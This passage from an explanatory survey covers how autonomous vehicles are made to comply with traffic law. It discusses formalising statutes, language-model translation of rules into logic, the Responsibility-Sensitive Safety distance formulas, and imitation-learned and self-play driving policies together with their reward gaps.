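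Nevada's turn-signal rule was also hard to formalise, though it looked easier. Drivers must signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet before turning in a business or residential district, and 300 feet elsewhere. The text sets no maximum distance, so Motional added one from other sources, while Kontrol did not. Read literally, "turn from a direct course" could include following a bend in the road. A car that changes its route at the last moment may break the rule in a way that no runtime check could have caught earlier. On a block shorter than 100 feet, a car that has just turned in can't legally turn out again. Another Nevada rule lets drivers travel no more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane, which conflicts with the 300-foot signal if entering the lane and turning from it count as separate manoeuvres.

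The researchers concluded that traffic law as written can't serve as a complete behaviour specification, and that this is more a gap in public policy than a problem for developers to solve alone. They recommended clearer drafting and a forum where industry, government and other road users could agree on interpretations. Two rules and two teams are too few to show how common such differences are, and that was not why the researchers published the formulas side by side. The trouble with the turn-signal rule still matters, because they had chosen it as the clear-cut case.

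### What logic can and cannot settle

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken examined Dutch law to find out which of these difficulties logic can solve. Logic can represent exceptions and most conflicts between rules well. Dutch law ranks many of its rules. For example, traffic signs override general rules, and police instructions override both. Engineers can turn such a ranking into explicit exceptions. Dutch drivers must keep right as far as possible, so the formula requires the car to keep right unless an exception applies, such as a motorway traffic jam or an official's instruction to leave the lane.

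Sometimes the statutes do not rank conflicting rules. The Dutch Supreme Court had to resolve one such conflict in 2002, when it ruled that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or pulling out, must give way even when the ordinary priority rules favour them.

Vague terms are harder to formalise. One article of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic. It fills gaps in the specific rules and overrides them when following them would be dangerous, so every specific rule has exceptions that nobody can list in full. Prakken mentions a Google car that Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed for safety.

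Prakken also points out that people accept some illegal driving, such as making a forbidden lane change to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. Autonomous driving should therefore be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed". Even so, engineers need to know what the law requires before they can decide when to depart from it.

Prakken compares three ways to make a car drive lawfully. In one, engineers code the rules and verify the design before the car goes on the road. This gives the strongest guarantee, but only for situations they foresaw.

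Alternatively, the car can carry a model of the law and reason about it while driving. It could then work out that a police officer's wave overrides a solid line, even if no engineer had considered that combination. It would still need a definition of "danger". Prakken doubts that it could get one from court cases, because there are too few and they are inconsistent.

A car can learn from examples how to treat a stationary van without being given definitions. But training does not guarantee that the car will behave correctly, and engineers can check the result only by testing it. Prakken argues that they still need a formal version of the law to decide which behaviour should pass the tests.

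Prakken suggests that government, industry and perhaps insurers agree on working standards for vague terms such as "danger". A standard only has to describe a way of driving that complies with the law, even if it doesn't cover everything the term means.

### Language models as translators

Formalising a whole traffic code by hand takes a lot of expert time. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules in the literature. Language models can draft formulas quickly, and researchers have begun to measure how often the drafts are right. An early system based on GPT-4 reached 72.91% accuracy, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

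In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules about solid lines on the road, taken from German court decisions, into Prolog, a logic programming language. The model translated 60% correctly from ordinary English and 55% from a simplified legal English. It got 75% right when the prompt made it identify who may do what and describe the scene before writing any code. The difference between 60% and 75% is only three rules, which is too few to rank the methods with much confidence.

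In one translation, a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left became a lane for traffic doing both. Every method failed to translate the rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model also translated "safe distance" into a term called "safe distance" without giving it a numerical value. Prolog has no built-in time operators, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban on proceeding.

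*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words each, into formal logic. It used two language models at two settings to generate four formulas per section. All four had the same meaning for only 25.0% of the sections, compared with 86.7% for a standard set of short robot instructions. Because the translations were in formal logic, a program could compare two formulas and produce an example of driving that satisfied one but not the other. A language model judged which examples fitted the legal text, and the system revised the formulas until they converged.

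Human reviewers passed 89 of the 106 formulas they checked (83.9%). The test was lenient because reviewers judged only whether the law also prohibited one example of driving that the formula prohibited, so a formula could miss other violations and still pass. The main weakness was missing vocabulary. For example, a section listing several kinds of aggressive driving became "never drive aggressively", and limits in feet or miles per hour were often omitted.

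Even a formula that Saha and colleagues present as a success is too permissive. Virginia law requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit and stay there until it has passed. In the formula, "as quickly as conditions permit" becomes "eventually", so a driver who blocked an ambulance for a mile and pulled over after it had gone would satisfy the formula.

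A car also has to know which provisions apply to the scene in front of it. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model match 310 Chinese provisions to traffic situations from a list of 227 labels. With no extra help, the model found 95.6% of the correct labels, but only 19.3% of the labels it chose were correct. For instance, it would match a provision that mentioned traffic lights to junctions and pedestrian crossings because they often occur together. Conventional fine-tuning on examples made the model too cautious, so it found only 39.0% of the correct labels.

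The best method trained a short prompt for each label. It found 95.3% of the correct labels, and 76.3% of the labels it chose were correct. A wrongly matched provision could forbid the car behind the van from making a lawful pass, and a missed one could allow it to make an unlawful pass.

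## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: formulas for safe distance and proper response

Traffic law requires drivers to keep a safe distance and not to endanger others, but often doesn't quantify either duty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS quantifies these duties with formulas for the distances a car should keep and for what it must do when a distance becomes too short. The car can check these formulas at any moment from current positions and speeds, without predicting what other drivers intend.

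### The following distance, step by step

Suppose a driverless car is following another car when the front car brakes as hard as it can. The required distance depends on both speeds and on four parameters:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
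- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating when the front car brakes. During the response time it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + ρ·a. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the rear car travels another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min). Meanwhile the front car travels v_f²/(2·b_max). The gap must cover the difference:

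d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. This happens when the front car is much faster, for example when it is travelling at 25 metres per second and the rear car at 10.

Now take both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the required distance is 56.5 metres. Changing one parameter at a time shows how much depends on the choice:

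| Response time | Rear car's braking | Required distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1.8 s |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 34.1 m | 1.7 s |

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, takes the example values in the last row from a calibration study. They give a safe distance of about 98 metres at 130 km/h. With the same reaction time, the German motorway formula of Maierhofer and colleagues requires only about 14 metres at that speed. The distances differ because the example assumes that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one, while the German formula allows for almost no difference in braking.

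People also disagree about what b_min means. Hasuo treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, while Koopman, Osyk and Weast treat it as the least braking that the brakes and road can deliver. Hasuo's reading gives a longer gap on a dry road, but only the other reading is safe on ice.

### Sideways gaps and oncoming cars

The formula for safe sideways distance follows the same pattern. It assumes that two cars side by side steer towards each other during the response time and then stop moving sideways. It also adds a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

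Suppose, with invented values, that each car can accelerate sideways at 0.2 m/s² for one second and then slow its sideways motion at 0.8 m/s², and that the required margin is 0.10 metres. Two cars driving straight need 0.35 metres between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 1.13 metres.

The formula for cars that meet head-on adds their two stopping distances. The car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder than the one in its proper lane. In the delivery van scene, the driverless car passes the van at 5 metres per second while another car approaches at 14. With a response time of one second, and braking of 4 m/s² for the driverless car and 3 m/s² for the other, they need about 70 metres between them. But they would be only 50 metres apart when the driverless car got back into its lane, so the last second or so of the pass would be unsafe. A planner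 that followed RSS would wait for the oncoming car to go by. Halving the response time cuts the required distance to 52 metres, which is still slightly more than the 50 metres available.

### The proper response

A situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances between two cars are both too short. Cars in neighbouring lanes can drive level with each other if the sideways distance is safe, and a car can follow directly behind another if the lengthwise distance is safe.

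When a situation becomes dangerous, the proper response depends on whether the longitudinal or lateral distance was safe just before. If the cars are in the same lane and the gap has become too short, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b_min after the response time, and the front car must not brake harder than b_max. If the cars were side by side and drifted too close, both must stop moving towards each other. Mobileye says the car brakes until it has restored the safe distance or stopped.

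Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines the proper response relative to the direction of the lane, not the position of the other car. If a car is too close to several others at once, instructions to move away from each of them could conflict. With lane-based responses, the car can always satisfy every constraint by slowing down and cancelling its sideways movement.

### Right of way

Under RSS, right of way at junctions is "given, not taken". A car with a green light has priority, but it must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. A car without priority should normally be able to stop before it enters the other car's path. If it is already in front and can't stop in time, the car with priority must brake.

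Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* acknowledges that the model can put all the blame on the car that had priority, even when most people would partly blame the car that pushed in. Mobileye defends this as conservative, since a driverless car will never insist on its priority.

That defence covers only half the cases. Under the same rule, a driverless car is also not to blame if it pulls out in front of a human driver who had priority and enough room to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the model to absolve the driverless car only when it was clearly blameless by common sense, and here the model seems more lenient. On the other hand, a car that never made anyone slow down could wait a very long time to join a busy road.

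### Hidden pedestrians and evasive action

A child might run out from behind any parked car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that a car prepared for the worst case would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second, even five metres from the parked cars. They judged this too slow and changed the definition of responsibility instead.

Under their definition, the car is not responsible if it meets two conditions. It must not accelerate after the child appears, and must brake by at least b_min once the response time is over. Its average speed from the child's appearance to the collision must also be lower than the child's. If x is the sideways distance to the hiding place, this gives a maximum speed of:

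v = b_min·(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x/b_min))

The car's stopping distance must be shorter than x. With a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², the car can travel at most 4.6 metres per second (17 km/h) at five metres from the parked cars. At two metres, the maximum is 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h), which is very slow for an ordinary residential street.

The second condition is hard to accept because it clears a car that hits a child, provided the child was moving faster. If both are moving very slowly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect that the damage shouldn't be severe. If the car is much slower than the child, they think it is common sense to blame the child. The point about damage is reasonable, but it's hard to imagine a parent or a court blaming a child for moving faster than the car.

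For hidden vehicles, the model assumes a maximum reasonable speed. A car edging out of a car park onto a street with a 30 km/h limit, for example, might allow for traffic at up to 60 km/h. If a driver arrives faster than that and the cars collide, only that driver is to blame.

RSS also requires some effort to avoid crashes that others cause. If another driver cuts in too close, the driverless car must brake even though it wasn't at fault. Mobileye's current list of rules goes further: "If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must." The car may have to swerve into the next lane, over a line it would not normally cross. Swerving is harder to check than braking because the car must establish that it won't cause a second crash. Hasuo notes that a rule allowing swerves as well as braking would permit shorter following distances.

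### Why a compliant car does not cause a collision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove their guarantee by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that, if it holds at one moment, it also holds at the next. The car starts from a standstill or a situation that is not dangerous. It reacts within the response time, stays within its limits on speed, acceleration and braking, and gives the proper response whenever a situation becomes dangerous.

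If the next moment is not dangerous, there can be no collision, because two cars must be too close both lengthwise and sideways before they can touch. If it is dangerous, there was a last safe moment, and the car has been responding properly ever since. The distance at that moment was long enough for this response to prevent a collision, provided the other car also kept within its limits. So if there is a collision, the other road user broke the rules and is responsible.

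Because of this proof, the car can check each nearby road user separately and obey all the resulting constraints, rather than check every possible future. If every road user complied, there would be no collisions.

Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) states the guarantee more broadly, as a belief that any car following the five rules "will never cause an accident". The theorem supports this only under the assumptions that the car knows where other road users are and how fast they are moving, that its brakes and the road deliver b_min, and that the front car stops no faster than b_max allows. The published proof also leaves out hidden road users and places without lanes, such as car parks, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the extension straightforward.

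Mobileye treats perception separately from planning, aiming for "zero events" in planning and the longest possible time between failures in perception. One perception subsystem uses only cameras and another uses radar and lidar, so both normally have to fail for the car to miss a pedestrian. If each missed a critical object once in 10,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would miss one at the same time far less often. Their failures may not be independent, however, because heavy rain can affect both at once.

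Some assumptions are also hard to check on the road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that RSS prevents collisions in a mathematical model of moving cars. It explains that the remaining problem is to detect during a drive when the proof applies.

Each type of scene also needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo points out that the number of scenes is huge. Mobileye applied RSS to 37 pre-crash scenarios from the US road safety regulator, which represent about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes. The scenarios come from 2004 crash data, which predates driverless cars on public roads and so includes no crashes caused by their errors.

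### Why the model is about blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with a car on a motorway, surrounded by other cars. If one of them swerves towards it, the surrounded car may be unable to avoid a collision. A car that had to rule out every collision could not drive at all, so they require only that it never cause one.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua also argue that statistics can't guarantee safety. They put the human rate at about one death per million hours of driving and think society will demand one per billion from machines. Showing that a car meets this standard would take about 30 billion miles of driving, roughly 150 times what Waymo had reported by 2026, and every software change would restart the count. A car that killed someone once every 100 million hours on average would have better than a one-in-three chance of driving 100 million hours without a death.

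The argument is strong for that target but weaker if the aim is to match human drivers, because a million hours is only about 30 million miles. Waymo's cars have driven several times that, though with many versions of the software.

Because RSS defines safety by blame, a car can satisfy it and still have collisions that its own errors helped cause. Suppose a driverless car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 m/s² because it has mistaken a plastic bag for a rock. A human driver 15 metres behind takes one second to react and travels 20 metres in that time, so the cars collide even if their brakes are equally good. Under RSS, only the human is to blame, for following too closely, no matter how often the driverless car makes this mistake.

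*Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* (Qi, 2024) argues that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety among human-driven vehicles, and proposes a driving strategy that tolerates human error. Hasuo agrees that crashes would continue, but thinks RSS would still help establish who was liable, which matters to manufacturers because unclear liability is a large business risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they are modelling common sense about blame, not its legal definition.

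A blame rule is useful because it gives one car a duty it can meet, but the rule is a poor measure of how safe it is to be near that car. In Censi and colleagues' rulebook experiment, giving the blame rule top priority led to a harder impact.

### Ice, hills and worn brakes

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the effect of varying RSS's physical assumptions. They confirmed the following-distance formula for common situations but found a gap in it. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast.

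The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. If a driverless car with good brakes (8 m/s²) follows a lorry with poor ones (4 m/s²), both at 20 metres per second and with the same one-second response time as before, the formula gives a safe distance of only 1.25 metres, because the car's stopping distance is only that much longer than the lorry's. But the car gains 3 metres on the lorry during the response time and another 4.5 before their speeds match. It therefore needs a gap of 7.5 metres, the distance given by the corrected formula of Koopman and colleagues.

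The error arises only if the car shortens its gap because the lorry has poor brakes. A car that always assumes the vehicle ahead can stop faster than it can itself will keep a longer gap than it needs. Estimating each vehicle's real braking ability would shorten the gap, but the original formula stops being reliable when it uses those estimates.

Friction is a bigger problem. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required distance for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. It was 40.5 metres when both cars had good grip, and 695 metres when the front car had good grip but the rear car was on ice. This can happen on a single road, since the front car's tyres may be on a cleared track while the rear car's are on ice beside it.

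Hills, bends and the condition of the brakes add to the uncertainty. Gravity works against the brakes on a downhill slope, and a tyre has less grip for braking while it is turning the car. Brakes fade when they overheat, and the driverless car may not be able to detect how worn its own are. A car that always allowed for the worst combination would leave hundreds of metres in front of it even on a dry summer day, and few people would want to use it.

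Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already said that the parameters could differ on wet roads, ice and snow. To do this, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph", and calculating the worst case within each. The car then switches between these smaller domains as conditions change. In near-freezing weather, it might switch to its ice settings before a bridge even if it has detected no ice.

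This keeps the proof intact within each small domain and shifts the uncertainty to whether the car chooses the right domain. That is an improvement because engineers can test how often the car chooses correctly. But if it wrongly chooses "dry", the proof still holds for dry roads and doesn't cover the road the car is on.

### Setting the parameters from human driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to help choose the parameters, and Mobileye suggests that one country might prefer longer gaps and another smoother traffic. An industry standard, IEEE 2846, also deals with the assumptions behind such parameters. Researchers have compared the formulas with recordings of human driving.

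*Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) tested the original formula and a modified one on 6,146 car-following episodes in Shanghai, of which 223 were safety-critical. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), which draws on the same driving study, describes the original formula as tending to be overly conservative and modifies the safe distance to make it less so without reducing safety.

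Crashes are too rare to provide much data for calibrating RSS parameters. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) therefore fits the parameters to both safe and safety-critical driving, and evaluates the result on recordings from Los Angeles.

*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts other road users' movements, estimates their acceleration and braking limits from how they have been moving. This makes the limits more realistic for ordinary traffic, but a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake hard in an emergency. In the first worked example, lowering b_max from 8 to 5 m/s² cuts the required distance from 56.5 metres to 41.5. If the driver ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², the following car is 15 metres too close.

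Human driving is also a doubtful standard. More than a third of the vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues checked on German motorways failed the safe-distance rule. Parameters fitted to those drivers would allow gaps too short to stop in. Calibration can show how far a proposed rule departs from normal traffic, which regulators need to know, but it can't determine how much risk they should accept.

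*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses driving data to estimate how road users share the duty of avoiding each other in a given scene, which is more basic than learning parameters. The car then doesn't have to plan for the worst that others might do. For example, if drivers on a motorway usually make room for merging cars, the car could presumably expect some room when it merges, at the risk of meeting a driver who doesn't give way.

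### Reaching the hard shoulder

RSS prevents a car from causing crashes, mostly by making it brake. If the car develops a fault on a motorway, it also needs to reach the hard shoulder, because a car that stops in the middle lane may have followed every RSS rule and still be in a dangerous place. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses this example to explain why the original rules are necessary but not enough.

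*Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022) extends RSS to cover reaching a goal as well as safety. The method works backwards from the goal. To stop at a chosen point on the shoulder, the car must be in the shoulder lane and moving slowly enough to stop there. To get into that lane, it must be in the next lane with a safe gap to move into, and so on back to where it started. Each stage has its own starting conditions and sequence of cruising, braking and accelerating.

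The proofs use program logic, which computer scientists developed to prove what a program will do. For each stage, they show that if a car meets the starting conditions, it will finish the stage, keep its safe distances throughout, and meet the conditions for the next one. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), deriving rules this way is easier to scale and maintain than doing each one with pen and paper. Hasuo and 14 co-authors reported that in their experiments the rules achieved both aims. The guarantee still depends on other drivers staying within the assumed limits, and several lane changes allow more time for one of them to exceed those limits.

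### NVIDIA's alternative and Mobileye's current systems

The chipmaker NVIDIA published a related model, the Safety Force Field, in 2019. It gives each road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop, and calculates the space the road user would pass through while carrying it out. If two road users would occupy the same space at the same time, they must act to reduce the overlap. Like RSS, the model relies on assumptions about how others can brake and steer. The main difference is that RSS uses separate lengthwise and sideways distances to assign blame, whereas the Safety Force Field works directly with the overlap.

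Mobileye still uses RSS, now alongside much more machine learning. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, a report on Shashua's talk at CES in 2025, lists four types of error that the company's safety architecture addresses. RSS deals with one of these, planning errors, such as misreading another driver's intentions. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes RSS as encoding "core safety principles that don't need to be learned", in a system that combines end-to-end learning with purpose-built algorithms. Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists "mathematical safety models" next to a "learned driving policy".

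In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) called RSS foundational to its safety architecture for vehicles and said it helps keep decisions "within verifiable safety boundaries". Neither that post nor *Compound AI* gives the response time or braking values that set those boundaries, so a reader can't tell whether a Mobileye car at 20 metres per second would keep 36 or 56 metres from the car ahead.

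## Driving policies learned from data and simulation

Engineers who use RSS must choose a response time and a braking rate before the car can calculate a following distance. A learned driving policy needs neither number, because its following distance comes from the drivers it copied or from the rewards and penalties it received in a simulator.

### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning starts with recordings of people driving. Each example pairs the scene at one moment with what the driver did next. A neural network predicts the driver's path, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the recorded path. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss and repeats this over millions of examples.

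Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, describe a planner that they trained this way at Waymo on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. The network received simple overhead pictures rather than camera images. These showed the lanes, traffic lights, speed limits and intended route, with other road users as boxes. It predicted ten future positions, a fifth of a second apart, along with the car's heading and speed. The loss for speed was:

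L = |predicted speed − recorded speed|

Similar terms covered position and heading.

With only this training, the car could get stuck behind a parked vehicle or hit it, even when there was room to pass. During training, the network always starts from where a human driver put the car, but on the road it starts from wherever its own last decision put it. At 10 metres per second, a steering error of one degree moves the car sideways by about 17 centimetres every second, or half a metre in three seconds. Human drivers are seldom that far off course, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The network's next prediction is therefore likely to be worse, and the car drifts further.

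Consider a hypothetical driving network that makes five decisions a second, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error each time. If it recovered at once from every error, it would average 0.3 bad decisions a minute. If it never recovered, every decision after the first error would also be bad, and doubling the drive from one minute to two would more than triple the average number of bad decisions, from about 41 to 149.

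In the recordings, a car that is already slowing near a stop sign is probably about to stop, so the network could also learn to keep braking without learning to look for the sign. It would then never start to brake when driving by itself. Bansal and colleagues dealt with this by hiding the car's past motion in half of the examples.

### ChauffeurNet's synthetic mistakes

Bansal and colleagues altered some of the recorded paths to teach the network to recover. They moved the middle of a path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth route back to the original course. On some of the altered paths, the car hit other vehicles or left the road, which the human drivers in the data had not done.

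They also added two explicit penalties, one for how much the car's predicted position overlapped with other road users and one for how much of the car was off the road. For a random half of the examples, they switched off the imitation loss, leaving these penalties and a few related terms. The two penalties were hand-written rules in a system meant to learn by imitation.

They tested several versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each scene. Most versions hit a parked car about half the time, while the final one hit it in 10% of cases, some of which left too little time to steer round it. When the car started off course on a bend, pure imitation never recovered and the final version always did. But the final version was worse at following a slow car than a version that gave imitation half its usual weight. In two of the 20 variations, it tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the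 edge of the road.

The final version also matched recorded human driving less closely than pure imitation did, although it drove far better. A low loss on recordings is therefore poor evidence that a policy is safe. The final version drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

### Why a good copy of human driving breaks the speed limit

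ChauffeurNet's speed loss compares the predicted speed with the driver's actual speed. The network receives the speed limit as an input, but this part of the loss does not enforce it.

Suppose five drivers use the same empty street, where the limit is 50 km/h, at 46, 50, 54, 56 and 60 km/h. Predicting 50 gives a total error of 24 km/h, while predicting the median, 54, gives 20, so training favours 54. A loss that squares each error would favour the average, 53.2, which is also above the limit. Likewise, if two drivers stop completely at a stop sign and three roll through at 5, 6 and 8 km/h, the prediction with the smallest total error is 5 km/h.

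Averaging can also produce a path that nobody drove. If half the drivers wait behind a delivery van and half pull out to pass it, the average path could run into the van's rear corner. Many newer models therefore learn a range of possible paths, which keeps waiting and passing separate. But the range also includes speeding, roughly as often as it occurs in the data. Maierhofer and colleagues found that 22% of the vehicles they checked on German motorways broke the speed rule.

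Engineers can discard recordings of illegal driving or restrict the network's output. Bansal and colleagues suggest restricting the output to make every path obey the speed limit. Both methods reintroduce the written rule. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a driving model, gives a more general reason why copying falls short: imitation is only a proxy for the goals that led the expert to act. A recording shows that a driver was travelling at 54 km/h, but not whether the driver was late for work or hadn't noticed the sign.

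### Rewards, simulators and self-play

Reinforcement learning can train a policy without recordings. The policy drives in a simulator and receives a score at each step, and the training program adjusts the policy to raise its total score. In self-play, copies of the policy also control the other road users, so the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum.

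In the largest published demonstration, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving, without human examples. The run took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, based on their estimate of under $5 per million kilometres.

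Their reward is a short behaviour specification:

| The policy gains points for | The policy loses points for |
|---|---|
| Reaching waypoints and its destination | Colliding, with a larger penalty at higher speed |
| Driving in the lane's direction | Leaving the road |
| Staying near the lane's centre | Exceeding comfortable acceleration or jerk |
| Making forward progress | Reversing |
| | Crossing a stop line at a red light |
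| | Taking time, except while stationary |

The list has no term for giving way, signalling or speeding, although the simulator caps each vehicle's speed. The main text also mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed list has one only for running red lights.

Each simulated driver had its own random weights for these terms. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No driver could see the others' weights, so the policy had to work without information about other drivers' habits. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also temporarily blinded up to 5% of drivers to other vehicles and had up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

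The trained policy beat the previous best programs on three outside benchmarks. In simulation, with every driver set to prioritise safety, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison is weak evidence of how the policy would perform on real roads, because the simulated traffic consisted of copies of the policy and the simulator largely left out perception.

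The policy also learned to negotiate, which is the stronger result. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Early in training, the cars crashed. Later, only those nearest the open lane got through. After about 90 million kilometres of training, they all merged reliably, although nobody had written a merging rule.

Whether the policy stops at red lights depends partly on the discount rate, which is set separately from the reward. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, so a point now counts for more than a point later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of a journey is worth 2 points, the penalty for running a red light is 1 point, and rewards lose 1% of their value every 0.3 seconds. Waiting 10 seconds lowers the value of the journey by about 0.56 points, so the policy waits. Waiting a minute lowers it by about 1.73 points,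 so the policy runs the light, as it would for any wait longer than about 21 seconds.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting red lights to 10 seconds during training. The policy also waited at the longer red lights in the benchmarks. An auditor who read only the reward would not know that how long the red lights lasted mattered.

### What the reward left out

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Apple's results using a similar reward, a network about a tenth of the size, and a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policy. Their results fell well short of Apple's.

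In their simulator, Sisask and colleagues represented a red light as a red line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the policy for touching it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy sometimes drove round the end of it on the wrong side of the road. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others occurred because the reward penalised a car only for touching the line during a red light, while the test also penalised cars that had crossed it earlier but weren't fully inside the junction when the light turned red. Apple's policy seems to have had a similar reward but rarely ran red lights in the same tests, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

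Sisask and colleagues left out a penalty for crossing stop lines because their map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, and they wanted the car to stop only when it had to yield. They then put pairs of cars on a collision course in 63 scenes, with one car on the main road and the other behind a stop line. No cars collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. When they hid the stop lines, the yielding changed in only one scene. The policy had learned to avoid collisions but apparently had not learned which car had priority.

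The car stopped for pedestrians waiting at a crossing 39% of the time. It drove over the crossing in front of pedestrians who were already walking across 15% of the time. A collision penalty does not teach a car to let someone cross if it can get past without hitting them.

Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded, which complicates the obvious remedy of rewarding cars for giving way. The German junction formulas define yielding, but they depend on chosen margins, such as one second, and leave out pedestrians. Engineers who remove a rule from the planner may still need to define it for the reward.

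Examples of human driving can teach a policy customs that its reward misses. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, and it uses a model of human driving to keep the policy's behaviour recognisable. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) finds that very little human driving data may be enough. With 100 maps in the simulator, adding 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 29.9% to 18.0%, while adding three hours cut them only to 24.0%. Self-play on 10,000 maps with no human data brought the rate down to 4.1%, so a wider range of streets did more than human data to reduce collisions.

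### What companies teach and what they keep explicit

Companies combine these methods. Their public accounts describe how their systems are designed in much more detail than the standard of driving they train those systems to meet.

Waymo trains one model component to combine camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another component, trained with Google's Gemini, is a vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge learned partly from text. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo finds such models too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial judgement, so it uses their output only as hints for the faster system. A decoder then predicts other road users' movements and generates the car's path. The system still includes detailed maps, recognisable objects and a runtime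 check as explicit elements.

Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving, but its cars have now driven many more miles by themselves. A learned program called the Critic searches those miles for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives and trains on them. The Critic has therefore taken over part of the expert human driver's role. It covers safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort. In its accounts, Waymo doesn't explain how the Critic weighs these criteria, or list the reward terms or the limits in the runtime check.

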